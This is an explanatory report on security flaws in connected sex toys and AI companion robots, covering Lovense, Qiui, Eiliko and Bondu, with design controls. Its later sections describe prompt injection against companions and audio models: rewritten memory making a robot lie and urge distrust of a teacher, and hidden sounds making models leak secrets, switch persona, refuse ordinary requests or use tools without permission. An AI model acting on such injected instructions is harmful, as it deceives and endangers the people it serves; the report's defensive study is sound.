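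Anyone who had an exposed email address could also log in to that account, because Lovense's servers issued login tokens without asking for a password. The tokens worked in several Lovense products, including its software for webcam performers, and on administrators' accounts.

One of those products, Lovense Connect, relays commands from outside services to a toy. An intruder who took over an account could therefore plausibly have controlled a toy in use, although public reports describe only access to accounts. A similar flaw affecting the Emily doll would expose more, because Lovense plans to store the doll's memory through its Remote app.

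#### Why performers were most at risk

Most users have little reason to publicise their Lovense username, but performers share theirs to attract tips and subscribers. The username was often the only link between a performer's stage name and their account, and the flaw let someone who knew it find the account's email address. That address might contain the performer's real name or appear in an older leak.

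Kaspersky calls such leaks a direct threat to the physical safety of sex workers who use webcams. *A smart sex toy that pings your employer?* (Lodge, 2018) warns that models may be fired, harassed, assaulted or shamed in front of their families. Lodge had found an earlier way that Lovense software could expose them. The Connect app contacted Lovense's server in the background even with no toy attached, so a performer who took the same phone to a day job could set off the employer's web filter. Lovense changed the app to make contact only when a toy was connected, and Lodge praised the company's quick response.

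Kaspersky advises people to register with a separate email address that contains no personal details. Such an address would have hidden a performer's name but not protected the account, because the login flaw worked with any registered address.

#### Nine years of reports

Researchers had warned Lovense about similar problems long before 2025. Kaspersky's history of the reports begins with the Internet of Dongs, a volunteer project that tests connected sex toys and helps researchers contact the manufacturers.

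| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Internet of Dongs identifies three flaws that expose email addresses |
| July 2017 | Pen Test Partners publishes a warning that outsiders can discover account emails and use them to hijack toys |
| 2022 | A researcher reports the email flaw and receives no answer |
| 2023 | One researcher reports both flaws and is offered two free toys; two others report the login flaw, and Lovense pays a bounty |
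| Late March 2025 | BobDaHacker and Eva report both flaws through the Internet of Dongs |
| April 2025 | They report them again on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports and payments |
| Early June 2025 | Lovense says it has fixed the login flaw; the researchers find that it still works |
| 28 July 2025 | BobDaHacker publishes |
| 30 July 2025 | Lovense releases fixes |

Lovense told the researchers that repairing the email flaw would take "approximately ten months, with at least four more months" to finish, according to a message quoted in TechRadar's *Lovense adult toy app leaks private user email addresses*. In the same message, the company said it had rejected a one-month fix, which would have forced every user to upgrade at once and cut off older versions of the app. Researchers typically allow about three months before they publish, according to Greenberg, and BobDaHacker waited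 about four.

Sources differ slightly on when the exposure ended. ThaiCERT's *Lovense Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Hijack Accounts and Expose User Emails* dates the completed patches to 30 July. Lovense said the same day that the update would take up to a week to reach everyone and that the company would then disable older versions. Kaspersky reports that the email flaw still worked in early August. These reports may all be right if old versions of the app kept working for a few days after the release.

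#### The charges and the reply

BobDaHacker accused Lovense of a "decade-long pattern" that included lying to researchers about fixes, making false statements to the press and putting old apps ahead of users' security. BobDaHacker also complained that Lovense paid researchers unevenly. Another researcher, Krissy, received $350 for reporting two flaws in 2023, including the login flaw, while BobDaHacker's team received $3,000 (Kaspersky reports $4,000).

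Lovense's chief executive, Dan Liu, replied in a statement, which Erotic Trade Only printed in full in *Lovense responds to security concerns*. Liu said the company had fixed both flaws and had no evidence that anyone had misused user data. Liu also said the 14 months were for rebuilding a complex system, and that extra resources had let the team finish "significantly ahead of schedule". Liu called it misleading to say the project could have been fixed in two days, and rejected accusations of neglect as "unfounded". Lovense told TechRadar that payments varied because HackerOne's rewards depend on a flaw's severity and other factors.

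Liu also said that lawyers were looking into legal action over "erroneous reports". SC UK's *Lovense Security Bugs Fixed* notes that the company did not answer when TechCrunch asked whether the phrase referred to press coverage or the researcher's disclosure.

One part of Lovense's defence has some support. BobDaHacker agrees that the team obtained email addresses by a different method from Krissy's, and Engadget reports that Lovense had blocked Krissy's method by early 2025. But the company seems to have blocked individual methods without fixing the underlying cause, since its software still used email addresses as identifiers and its login system still accepted them as proof of identity.

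The claim about finishing early is harder to accept. Lovense's fix required users to update to the latest version, an option the company had rejected a few weeks earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much of the longer rebuild was complete, but publication appears to have changed the company's willingness to force an upgrade more than it changed the engineering.

Liu's statement that there was no evidence of misuse also needs qualifying. After BobDaHacker published, the creator of a people-search website and some friends contacted the researcher. According to Kaspersky, they were unhappy because they had apparently been using the flaws to harvest email addresses. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently, but it gives users a reason to assume that strangers may have linked their usernames to their email addresses.

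### Data that the makers' own apps created

Two women sued Standard Innovation, the maker of the We-Vibe vibrator, alleging that the toy and its app had collected their email addresses, settings and records of use, according to The Hustle's *Hackers will hack anything*. In March 2017 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement. Standard Innovation did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to destroy the data, Courthouse News reported. It also agreed to stop collecting email addresses, according to NPR's *Vibrator maker to pay millions over claims it secretly tracked use* (2017).

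About 300,000 people had bought the toy and 100,000 had used the app. The company expected each app user who filed a claim to receive around $500. Paying that amount to all 100,000 would have cost $50 million, more than 13 times the fund, so the estimate depended on very few of them filing claims. Fortune (2017) reported that app users had to give their names and phone numbers to claim. To receive the larger payment, people whose sexual privacy the company had allegedly invaded therefore had to identify themselves as users of the vibrator.

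Later in 2017, a Reddit user found a six-minute audio recording that Lovense's Android app had left on the phone. The app has a feature that turns surrounding sound into vibrations, and it had failed to delete the temporary file where it stored that sound. Some people took the recording as evidence of spying, but Internet of Dongs' *Destroying the Reddit Lovense Remote Vuln Conspiracy* concluded that it was a leftover temporary file. Lovense said the file never went to its servers and that each new recording replaced the last. According to Help Net Security's *Teledildonics maker Lovense fixes bug to delete recordings of user sessions* (2017), the company released a version that deletes the file after each session and checks again when the app starts.

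Temporary files that a toy app leaves behind can still do harm on a shared or infected phone. Munro saw toy apps write such files to phone storage that every other app could read. Developers can avoid this by keeping the files in the app's private storage and deleting them when the feature closes.

### Losing control of something worn on the body

The Qiui Cellmate is a chastity device with a Bluetooth lock that the wearer can let someone else control through an app. Lomas (2020), in *Smart male chastity lock cock-up*, reported that Qiui's server answered requests without checking who had sent them. Anyone could have locked every device and prevented the wearers from releasing themselves. The server also gave out names, phone numbers, passwords, private chats and the precise locations where people had opened the app.

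Lomas wrote that the Cellmate had no physical unlock and that a trapped wearer would need an angle grinder or similar tool. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Stuck in your smart chastity device?* (2020), Qiui's founder, Jake Guo, said it was "simply not true" that users could get stuck, because they could break the cap open with a screwdriver. Lomas had also found a way to free the lock by prising off a cover, but thought an emergency department would be the better first choice. Either way, a release that requires the wearer to break the device is poorly suited to emergencies.

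The missing release also made the flaw harder to contain. Pen Test Partners would usually ask a company to take a leaking server offline during repairs, but taking this one offline would have locked in anyone wearing a Cellmate at the time.

PinkNews' *Hacker takes control of men’s electronic chastity cages* (2021) reported that an attacker later seized control of some Cellmates and demanded payment in bitcoin. According to The Hustle, one victim received a demand for $750 but was not wearing the device at the time.

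Security researchers disagree about how serious it is to hijack a vibrator. Munro wrote that taking over a typical toy "isn't particularly serious" because the intruder can only change its vibration, but the same article suggests that the law might one day treat such an intrusion as sexual assault or even rape. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's news site, raises the same question about someone who sends commands to a device in use without consent. The two judgments are compatible if physical injury and violation of consent count as separate harms. A stranger who operates a toy inside someone's body commits a serious violation even if the motor stays within its normal range.

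Some devices could also cause injury. ESET's *Sex in the digital era* warns that an attacker might alter a toy's firmware to hurt the user. According to Cyber Daily, research for the British government raised the possibility of forced overheating. Kaspersky, however, considers the odds of a real hijacking "pretty slim" and data leaks the more realistic danger. A product that can lock, heat or grip needs physical safeguards before it goes on sale. For other products, an operator with little money should probably secure accounts and data first.

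#### Reports from 2026

Publicly named flaws in sex toys themselves are hard to find for 2026. Recent warnings mostly concern the apps and their data, and Cyber Daily's report identifies no flawed product. Lovora, which allegedly exposed 496,000 email addresses in February, is a couples' app, not a device. Have I Been Pwned's *Lovora Data Breach* reports that the app's maker did not respond to several contact attempts. Toys may have improved, or few people may be testing them. Lovense's flaws were first reported years before they were widely publicized, so a single year with few named flaws is weak evidence that toys are safe.

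### Rules for the next product

#### No email address as an internal identifier

When one user's software refers to another user, it should replace the email address with the same random number that keeps stored chats separate from names. To check this, a tester can create two accounts, have them message, mute and befriend each other, and search everything the first account's app sends or receives for the second account's email address. The tester should repeat the search for every app that shares the account system, because a fix in one may leave another exposed.

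#### No login without proof of identity

An email address identifies an account but doesn't prove that the person entering it is the owner. The server should issue a token only after the person supplies a password, a passkey (a login secret stored on the user's device) or a code sent to an address already on file. A token for one product should not give access to others, and taking control of a toy should require fresh approval from the wearer. Administrators need a second proof of identity because one administrator account may give access to many others.

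#### Retirement dates for old apps

Old software prolonged the danger in several of these cases. In 2025, Lovense delayed a fix to keep old apps working. In 2017, Munro noted that the company had released a much more secure app but had not moved all its users to it. Qiui fixed most of the Cellmate's problems in a new version of its server interface but left the old version running.

When it sells a toy, a maker should say how long it will support each version of its app, and that period should last at least as long as the law requires security updates. The server should refuse connections from a version once its support ends, or sooner if someone finds a serious flaw. Basic Bluetooth control should work without the server, so that retiring an app does not make a $200 toy useless. Some customers will complain about a forced upgrade, but Lovense's original plan to avoid one would have left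 every customer's email address exposed for about 13 months longer.

#### A physical override

The wearer needs a way to stop or release the device that works without a phone, a network or the maker's server. For a vibrator, this can be a button that cuts power to the motor and that no remote command can override. Most toys still have physical buttons, according to Kaspersky, but their usefulness varies. In its *Lovense Lush 4 Review* (2026), SEXTECHGUIDE complains that the toy's one button and three speeds send the user back to the app every time. That is inconvenient, but a stop button that a partner's next command can cancel would be a safety fault.

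Any device that restrains the wearer needs a mechanical release that works with a flat battery. A heated device needs a hardware temperature limit that altered firmware cannot change. Testers should switch off the server while the device is in use and confirm that it stops or unlocks.

#### A working channel for coordinated disclosure

Lovense already had the outward signs of a good disclosure programme. It joined HackerOne in 2018 and paid researchers, and Internet of Dongs' *More Partners And Success* named it, with the toy maker Kiiroo, as an example for the rest of the industry. But after paying researchers, the company declared flaws fixed that they could still reproduce. A maker should close a report only after the person who sent it, or an independent tester, confirms that the flaw is gone. It should also compare each new report with earlier ones, because a second, similar report suggests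 that the first repair missed the cause.

Qiui answered Pen Test Partners quickly in April 2020 but missed three of its own deadlines over the next six months, and at one point said it had "only" $50,000. Lomas published the findings in October, after other researchers had independently found problems. In December, Qiui's European distributor offered a security test of the mobile app as reassurance, although the flaws Lomas had described were in the server. A server test followed in January 2021, and the distributor said that Qiui had resolved the problems.

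Lomas's article may have helped the attacker who demanded ransoms, since the demands became public about three months later, but Lomas had withheld significant details. Several people had also found flaws on their own, so silence would not have kept the Cellmate safe for long.

Makers should publish a contact for security reports, agree on a repair date with the researcher, and promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, which looked at 75 companies, found that many makers of connected products already provide a contact. Small firms without security staff can ask the Internet of Dongs to mediate, as the researchers did with Lovense and Qiui.

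## Securing companion robots and toys that run on language models

Someone who hijacks a connected vibrator can change how it moves, while an intruder in a talking robot may be able to read months of conversation and change what the robot says next. This is because a language model adds to an ordinary connected device a store of intimate conversation logs and a persona with a companion memory, which the maker's server sends to the model as text with each message. Anyone who can edit that text can change the robot's replies without touching its hardware or retraining its model. Lovense plans to keep the Emily doll's memory in the cloud too, so the lessons from children's toys apply to adult products.

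### Why owners may not notice a hijacked companion

My Friend Cayla, a doll voted Innovative Toy of the Year in 2014, could talk long before toys had language models. *Germany told parents to destroy this talking doll* (Toohey, 2026) describes how the doll sent a child's speech over Bluetooth to a phone app, which searched the internet for an answer. Three years after the award, the German government told parents to destroy the doll, which it regarded as a concealed spying device. The weakness was in the Bluetooth link, so an intruder had to be near the child.

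An intruder can reach an internet-connected device from anywhere. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) describes an American whose Ecovacs vacuum cleaner began insulting him with racial slurs after someone hacked it. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other services. The slurs were clearly abnormal for a vacuum cleaner, but the owner of a companion robot expects it to talk, express opinions and bring up personal matters, so an intruder's false statement in its usual voice might pass as ordinary conversation.

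Owners also have reasons to trust the toy. Common Sense Media tested three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and concluded that such toys use features deliberately designed to create emotional attachment. According to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*, Miko told researchers that it was "alive" and "sentient". A child who thinks of a toy as a living friend seems less likely to question its false statements, though neither finding measures this.

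### Eiliko: 68,000 robots that an outsider could reach

Energize Lab sells Eiliko, a small companion robot that connects to Wi-Fi and can store conversations on servers in China. In October 2026 The Verge reported that the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations, about 190 per robot, from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. According to TechSpot, the data included more than 31,000 children's profiles, and the largest share of the data came from the United States.

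Energize Lab's software had built profiles of users from their conversations. These listed names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits, and Azdoufal said the company stored them with email and IP addresses. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker as "kind, empathetic, hardworking" and said she "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". A fraudster would normally need weeks to gain someone's trust and learn that much.

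The database also had a search function. Azdoufal searched for "suicide" and retrieved passages in which users had asked about death. An intruder could have found the people in most distress this way, without reading 13 million conversations, and then changed what their robots told them.

Photographs of children and short audio recordings were available at public web addresses. Most of the recordings TechSpot describes were brief commands to the robots, but in a longer one a baby was crying in the background. Some of the images, which came from a larger robot with a camera, were unencrypted.

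#### The reporter's robot

The Verge also checked whether Azdoufal could reach a new customer's conversations. A reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes. Hollister had asked the robot whether it passed on what it heard, and it had answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." A language model can generate that assurance regardless of what the server does with the conversation.

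Azdoufal then remotely changed the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot began to call Hollister "Martha", said that a car crash had killed Hollister's parents and argued that the Earth is flat. When Hollister cited a teacher who disagreed, the robot replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had verified the claim itself. That reply may be more dangerous than the false claim, because the robot was urging its listener to distrust someone who could have corrected the claim.

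Some safeguards worked. The robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. When Hollister asked whether vaccines cause autism, it avoided a falsehood by saying it was "still learning about that topic", but it did not give the correct answer, which is no. In a later test, Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet, and the robot gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

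This mixed result is unsurprising. A model's training may lead it to refuse some dangerous requests even after an intruder rewrites its instructions, and a filter can check for sexual language. But "your parents died in a car accident" is an ordinary sentence, and a filter cannot identify it as false without information about the family.

Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once. The Verge's test altered only one robot, with its owner's consent, so nobody has demonstrated the fleet-wide attack. Hollister knew about the manipulation, so the test shows what an intruder could make the robot say, but not whether an unsuspecting owner would believe it.

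### Bondu: a console open to anyone with a Google account

Bondu makes a talking stuffed toy for children. In January 2026, WIRED reported that two researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had signed in to the company's web console with an ordinary Google account. Parents used the console to check on their children's conversations, and staff used it to monitor the toys.

WIRED reported on access to records that included more than 50,000 chat transcripts, covering almost every conversation that parents or staff had not deleted. The records also included children's names and birth dates, the names of family members, the goals parents had chosen for their child, and summaries of past chats. A stranger with this information could talk to a child as though they were a friend of the family. The report does not describe changes to what the toys said.

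The console checked that a visitor had a Google account, but not which children's records that person was entitled to open.

The company had been more careful about what the toy said. It offered $500 to anyone who could get an inappropriate response from the toy, and said on its website that nobody had succeeded in more than a year. Parents could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the product was safe, but the challenge did not test who could read what their children said.

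### How the makers responded

WIRED reported that Bondu took the console offline within minutes of hearing from the researchers and reopened it the next day with a proper login. Its chief executive, Fateen Anam Rafid, said a broader security review had followed and that the company had found no evidence of access by anyone except the researchers. The reliability of that finding depends on Bondu's access records, which outsiders have not seen.

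Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, according to TechSpot. Its silence is a particular problem because an intruder could alter the robots' memories, so owners need to know both whether anyone besides Azdoufal got in and whether their robot's memory is still accurate. Parents of children with Bondu toys needed to know only whether anyone else had got in.

Bondu's response was clearly better, but its repair was also easier. A company can close a web console while its toys keep working, whereas Eiliko robots can't talk without their server. A maker can run its staff tools and its conversation service as separate systems, so that it can shut down one without the other.

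A company's quick reply about a security flaw is useful only if it is correct. Earlier in 2026, Azdoufal found a flaw in DJI's robot vacuum cleaners. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw the previous week. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed thousands of the robots still reporting in live, including the journalist's own review unit. DJI then acknowledged the flaw and described two patches.

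### Controls for the next robot

A small toy maker should start by fixing its permission checks and staff console, because both fixes are cheap and protect every stored conversation. The remaining controls limit what an intruder can do after getting past these two.

#### A separate credential for each robot

A device credential is a secret that a robot uses to identify itself to the server. If every robot carries the same one, anyone who extracts it from a single toy can impersonate any robot in the fleet. The maker should give each robot its own key at the factory, stored in a chip designed to prevent copying. The server can then link each key to one account and cancel that key without affecting other customers.

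The server also has to check what each credential permits. Fortune (2026) reported that DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. This gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI blamed a fault in how its servers validated permissions and said it had always encrypted the connections. Encryption stops other people from reading the traffic but does not stop a server from sending one customer's data to another.

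The same check should cover commands between devices. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) mentions Shark vacuum cleaners that could command each other. A companion robot rarely needs to control another, so the server should refuse such commands by default.

The two-account test for chat apps also works for robots, with one robot registered to each account. Neither robot's credential should give access to the other's chats, photographs, memory or settings, or allow commands to it. The tester should then revoke one robot's credential and confirm that only that robot loses access.

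#### A staff console closed to the public

Parents and staff should use separate websites. The parents' site should have no function that can open another family's records, even for someone who finds a flaw in its login. The staff console should accept only accounts on a list of current employees, require a physical security key, and be unreachable from the open internet. Margolis warned that even after Bondu fixed the problem, one employee with a weak password could expose the data again.

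A search across all users' conversations is among the most dangerous functions a console can offer. Automatic checks on incoming messages can instead do the safety work staff may want it for, such as finding users who mention suicide. A reviewer then sees one flagged extract at a time, and an intruder who takes over the reviewer's account can't look up every isolated or suicidal user.

The console should also have separate permissions for reading and editing. A support agent who needs to see why a robot gave a strange answer doesn't need to change its persona. An intruder who steals that agent's login may then be able to read some conversations, but won't be able to change how the robots behave.

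#### Signed changes to prompts and memory

A digital signature lets software check who approved a piece of text. The maker holds a private key that creates signatures, and the server has a matching public key that can only check them. If a single character changes after signing, the check fails. The software that assembles the prompt should check every part before each reply and leave out any memory that fails. If the safety rules or persona fail the check, the robot should stop talking, because continuing without them would be unsafe. An intruder who can edit the database but lacks the private key could then disable a robot, but not give it a new personality.

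The parts of the prompt need different signatures because different people and programs write them. A possible arrangement is:

| Text sent to the model | Who may change it | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Two employees together, with a key kept offline | Text and version number |
| Persona | The release team, or the owner from approved options | Text, version number and robot model |
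| Companion memory | The memory-writing software, or the owner | Text, account, date and source conversation |
| Recent messages | Nobody, once the server has received them | Text, account and time |

The account number prevents an intruder from copying a genuine memory from one person's records into another's. The version number lets the server reject an old persona with a known fault, even though its signature is still valid.

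A signature shows where a memory came from but not whether it is true. If a visitor tells the robot that the owner's parents have died, the memory-writing software may store and sign the statement. An instruction hidden in a sound might have the same effect. Signing also fails if an intruder takes over the memory-writing software, because that software must hold the signing key. The maker can reduce this risk by running the software on a separate machine that staff accounts cannot reach.

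A second program should check the robot's replies before the speech software reads them aloud. The maker should keep that program's settings outside the system prompt so that a rewritten persona can't switch it off. Such a filter might have blocked the sexual commands in the Eiliko test. It probably would not have caught the false claim about Hollister's parents, so the memory also needs protection.

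#### Limits on commands to the whole fleet

Makers sometimes have to change every robot, for instance to install a security update, but they almost never need to rewrite every robot's memory at once. The server can therefore limit how many robots' memories a staff account can edit per hour. If the limit were 20, an intruder with one staff account would need 3,400 hours, or about 142 days, to reach all 68,000 Eiliko robots. The maker would have a good chance of noticing in that time, especially if an alert went off whenever an account reached its limit.

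A new persona eventually has to reach every robot, so the maker should release it in stages. It could send the update to 1% of the fleet (680 Eiliko robots) and wait a day before sending it to more. A different employee should approve each stage. The server has to enforce these limits, because an intruder who controls the console can bypass any limits enforced only in its interface.

Staged releases slow down urgent repairs. If an update makes robots encourage self-harm, the fix shouldn't have to wait a day at each stage. The maker can let two commands reach the whole fleet immediately, one to pause all conversation and one to restore the last approved version. An intruder could misuse the pause, but silent robots are less dangerous than robots relaying an attacker's instructions. Sudden silence might distress someone who relies on a companion, so the robot should play a recorded explanation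 stored on the device.

#### A history of memory changes that owners can read

The app should show the current memory and each change to it, with the old text, the new text, the time and the source, such as a conversation, the owner's own edit, a staff account or a software update. An owner who saw only the current memory would not know that someone had altered it. With a record of changes, the owner in the Eiliko test would have seen that the name "Martha" did not come from any conversation.

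Most people will never open this page, so the app should alert the owner when a staff account or an unknown source changes the memory. It should also let the owner restore the memory to an earlier date. After a breach, the maker could offer to undo every change that can't be traced to a conversation, instead of erasing the whole memory.

An intruder who can rewrite memories might also try to rewrite the history. To help detect this, each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from its text. If someone changes or removes an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The owner's phone should keep a copy of the latest hash, since an intruder with full control of the server could otherwise alter an entry and recompute all the hashes that follow.

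Someone could also misuse the history. If an owner deletes a memory about a diagnosis, the page must not keep the old text as proof of the deletion, but it can record that the owner deleted an entry and when. For a child's toy, the maker has to decide how much of the history parents can read, because a teenager may have confided something about them.

#### A switch that cuts off the microphone

Common Sense Media found that some AI toys listen constantly. A mute button in the app doesn't solve this if a command from the server can turn the microphone back on. DJI's flaw let Azdoufal activate microphones in other people's homes. A hardware switch physically disconnects the microphone, so software can't turn it back on. The same circuit should control a light that shows when the microphone has power.

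Owners will sometimes forget to use a microphone switch. For young children, a button that powers the microphone only while they hold it down may work better, although it makes conversation less natural and could exclude a child who can't press it. An engineer can test either control by installing software that tries to record continuously and confirming that it captures nothing while the switch is off or the button is released. A robot with a camera also needs a cover that slides over the lens.

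The switch does not affect recordings already on the server or cover the robot's own voice. The spoken replies that Miko exposed often contained children's names, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026).

#### No outside trackers on the transcript screen

A secure robot can still leak conversations through its phone app. Jazlan and colleagues found three chatbot websites sending readable text to an analytics company, and a toy's app could do the same if its developer put similar code on the screen where parents read transcripts. A tester can discuss an invented fact with the robot, open the transcript in the app, and search the phone's outgoing traffic for that fact. The fact should appear only in traffic to the maker's servers.

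## Testing whether sounds can give the device orders

Eiliko's memory was altered through the server, but someone could also attack a companion through its microphone, without logging in. A companion's microphone picks up visitors, televisions and phone calls as well as its owner. In prompt injection, a language model treats text or sound from an outsider as an instruction. An operator can't control what people say or play in a user's home, so it has to limit what any sound can make the device do.

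### Two ways to get speech into a model

The older design, called a cascade, uses speech recognition software to turn sound into text, a language model to read the text and write a reply, and speech software to read the reply aloud. The newer design uses an audio-language model, which processes the sound directly. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A cascade adds delay and loses tone of voice and overlapping speech, but engineers can read the transcript and see where an error began. An audio-language model keeps more of the sound, but its intermediate decisions are harder to trace.

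Neither design reliably separates the owner's requests from everything else in the room. Suppose an owner is chatting to a doll when a character on television says, "Read me your last message." In a cascade, the owner's words and the character's may end up in the same transcript with nothing to show who said what. Extra software can label the speakers, but the model still has to determine whose requests to follow. An audio-language model can detect that the voices differ, but it receives the owner's orders and the background noise through the same input.

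Xu and colleagues point out that recognising a speaker does not establish what that person is allowed to do. A companion has to determine whether anyone is addressing it, who is speaking, and whether that person may make the request. Even if it gets the first two right, it can still obey a guest who lacks permission.

### Speech that everyone in the room can hear

In the simplest case, a device responds to speech meant for someone else, without anyone trying to trick it. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,152 short scenes with two or three human speakers, half in English and half in Mandarin. Some tests stopped the scene while people were still talking to each other, so the right response was silence. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered anyway 21.5% of the time, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting 28.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.2%. The open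 models answered at least 66% of the time, except for one that rarely answered anything.

In other scenes, one speaker asked for an action that only a second speaker could authorize, and the second speaker had approved it, refused it or not decided. GPT Realtime 2.1 handled 86.5% of these scenes correctly, and the best open model handled 63.5%. When the second speaker had expressed no view, the open models went ahead in 28.6% of cases.

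A companion company can't solve that last problem just by buying better speech recognition. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a perfect transcript that named each speaker, the open models went ahead in 33.3% of the same cases. The two Gemini models still failed 10–22% of the authority and secrecy scenes they read as transcripts. The scenes used scripted, synthetic speech and none involved a companion, so the rates in a real home may differ.

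In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a risk closer to companion use, in which one person tells a device a secret and another person later asks about it. They told nine models to keep a speaker's secret from anyone else, then had either the same voice or a different one ask about it. Most open models did no better than chance at deciding whether to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, made the right choice 76% of the time in English. When the wrong person asked, it withheld the secret in about 77% of cases.

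Its accuracy fell to 66% when nobody had asked for secrecy and the model had to infer that, for example, a worry about medical results was private. People confiding in a companion seldom ask it to keep quiet, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern in recordings by 18 volunteers.

### Sounds that people do not notice

A device can respond to commands its owner doesn't hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) demonstrated this with inaudible commands to Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The commands started a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system in an Audi. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio described how a television or a participant in a video call could deliver such commands to a nearby phone, so an attacker would not have to enter the home.

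Those assistants matched speech to a fairly small set of commands. A language model can interpret almost any request, and many products let it use tools such as email.

#### The April 2026 study

Chen, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) tested 13 open audio-language models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They altered recordings of speech, music and other sounds so slightly that listeners would be unlikely to notice. The attacker in their tests controlled only the recording and did not know what the user would ask about it.

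The attacks targeted six kinds of misbehaviour, with average success rates of 79–96% depending on the kind. Success rates were lower on SpeechGPT, an older model, at 15–42%. Three of the models could use tools, and the sounds made them search the web, download a file, or read a calendar and email its contents. The calendar attack succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but 59% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

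Chen and colleagues then tried the sounds on three commercial voice services, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral:

| Target behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
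| Taking on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Using a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues tested the services with 50 sounds that had already worked on a model running on their own computers. The percentages in the table therefore measure how well successful attacks transferred, not how often a new attempt would work. The tests used developer interfaces, and the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test phones, smart speakers or other finished devices. The results don't establish that the same sounds would work when played through a loudspeaker across a bedroom.

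The attack also required full access to a model's parameters. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* notes that this limited the researchers to open models, but that commercial products built on them were also vulnerable. Many small companies build on open models because these are cheap and permit sexual content, so a companion maker can't assume that the need for full access protects it. Chen and colleagues reported the flaws to both companies before publishing.

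#### Sounds played in real rooms

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence about real rooms in *Piggybacking on Perception*, which studies sounds that overlap with the user's own speech. In computer-mixed recordings, 11 models followed the outsider's instruction 49% of the time on average, from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's low score is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because the model carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody was interfering and would often fail to follow an attacker's instructions too.

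Average success also varied with the type of sound, from 6% to 82%. With a real loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the speaker faced the device to 28% when it was off to the side. In a few trials, an attack still worked from five metres away.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on a commercial phone running the Doubao AI assistant, with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory. With the sounds that were hardest to hear, the phone carried out the hidden instruction about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. In one demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location. This is good evidence that such attacks can work outside a computer simulation, but the test covered only one phone and a few rooms, so it doesn't establish how often they would work elsewhere.

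An owner may still notice that a device has been hijacked. In the mixed recordings, the models completed the user's own request only 25% of the time, compared with 76% without interference. An owner who asks for a bedtime story and doesn't get one has a reason to check what the device did instead.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues found that five leading models differed widely in how well they resisted four kinds of attack. An operator therefore needs results for the model it uses, and has to repeat the tests when the supplier updates that model.

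### What could follow in a companion

There appears to be no public report of anyone using prompt injection by sound against a companion app, doll or toy. The nearest public case involves humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu) describes an attack in which one spoken or typed sentence to the robot's onboard language model led to control of the robot. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a Unitree robot that rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist, after Qu had taken it over. The article does not say whether Qu got in by voice that time.

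The table separates what researchers have demonstrated on other products from what might follow in a companion with similar abilities.

| Ability | Demonstrated elsewhere | Inference for a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling conversations | Models told one speaker's secret to another | A visitor asks about the owner's past chats and hears the answer |
| Saving memories | Sounds made models adopt a different persona | The companion saves a false memory that lasts after the sound has stopped |
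| Messaging other people | A phone sent its user's location to an attacker | The companion sends part of an intimate conversation log to a stranger |
| Moving | A sentence led to control of a humanoid robot | A doll or connected toy moves when its owner has not asked it to |

Recall seems the most likely of these to cause harm soon, because a curious person only has to ask an ordinary question. For example, a partner who suspects an affair could ask the doll about it.

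A sound might move the device without containing an explicit command. Lovense's companion software adjusts a connected toy according to the tone of the conversation. Nobody has demonstrated this, but a sound that changed the tone might also change what the toy does, even if the model had no tool for controlling motors.

### Reviewing what the voice channel can do

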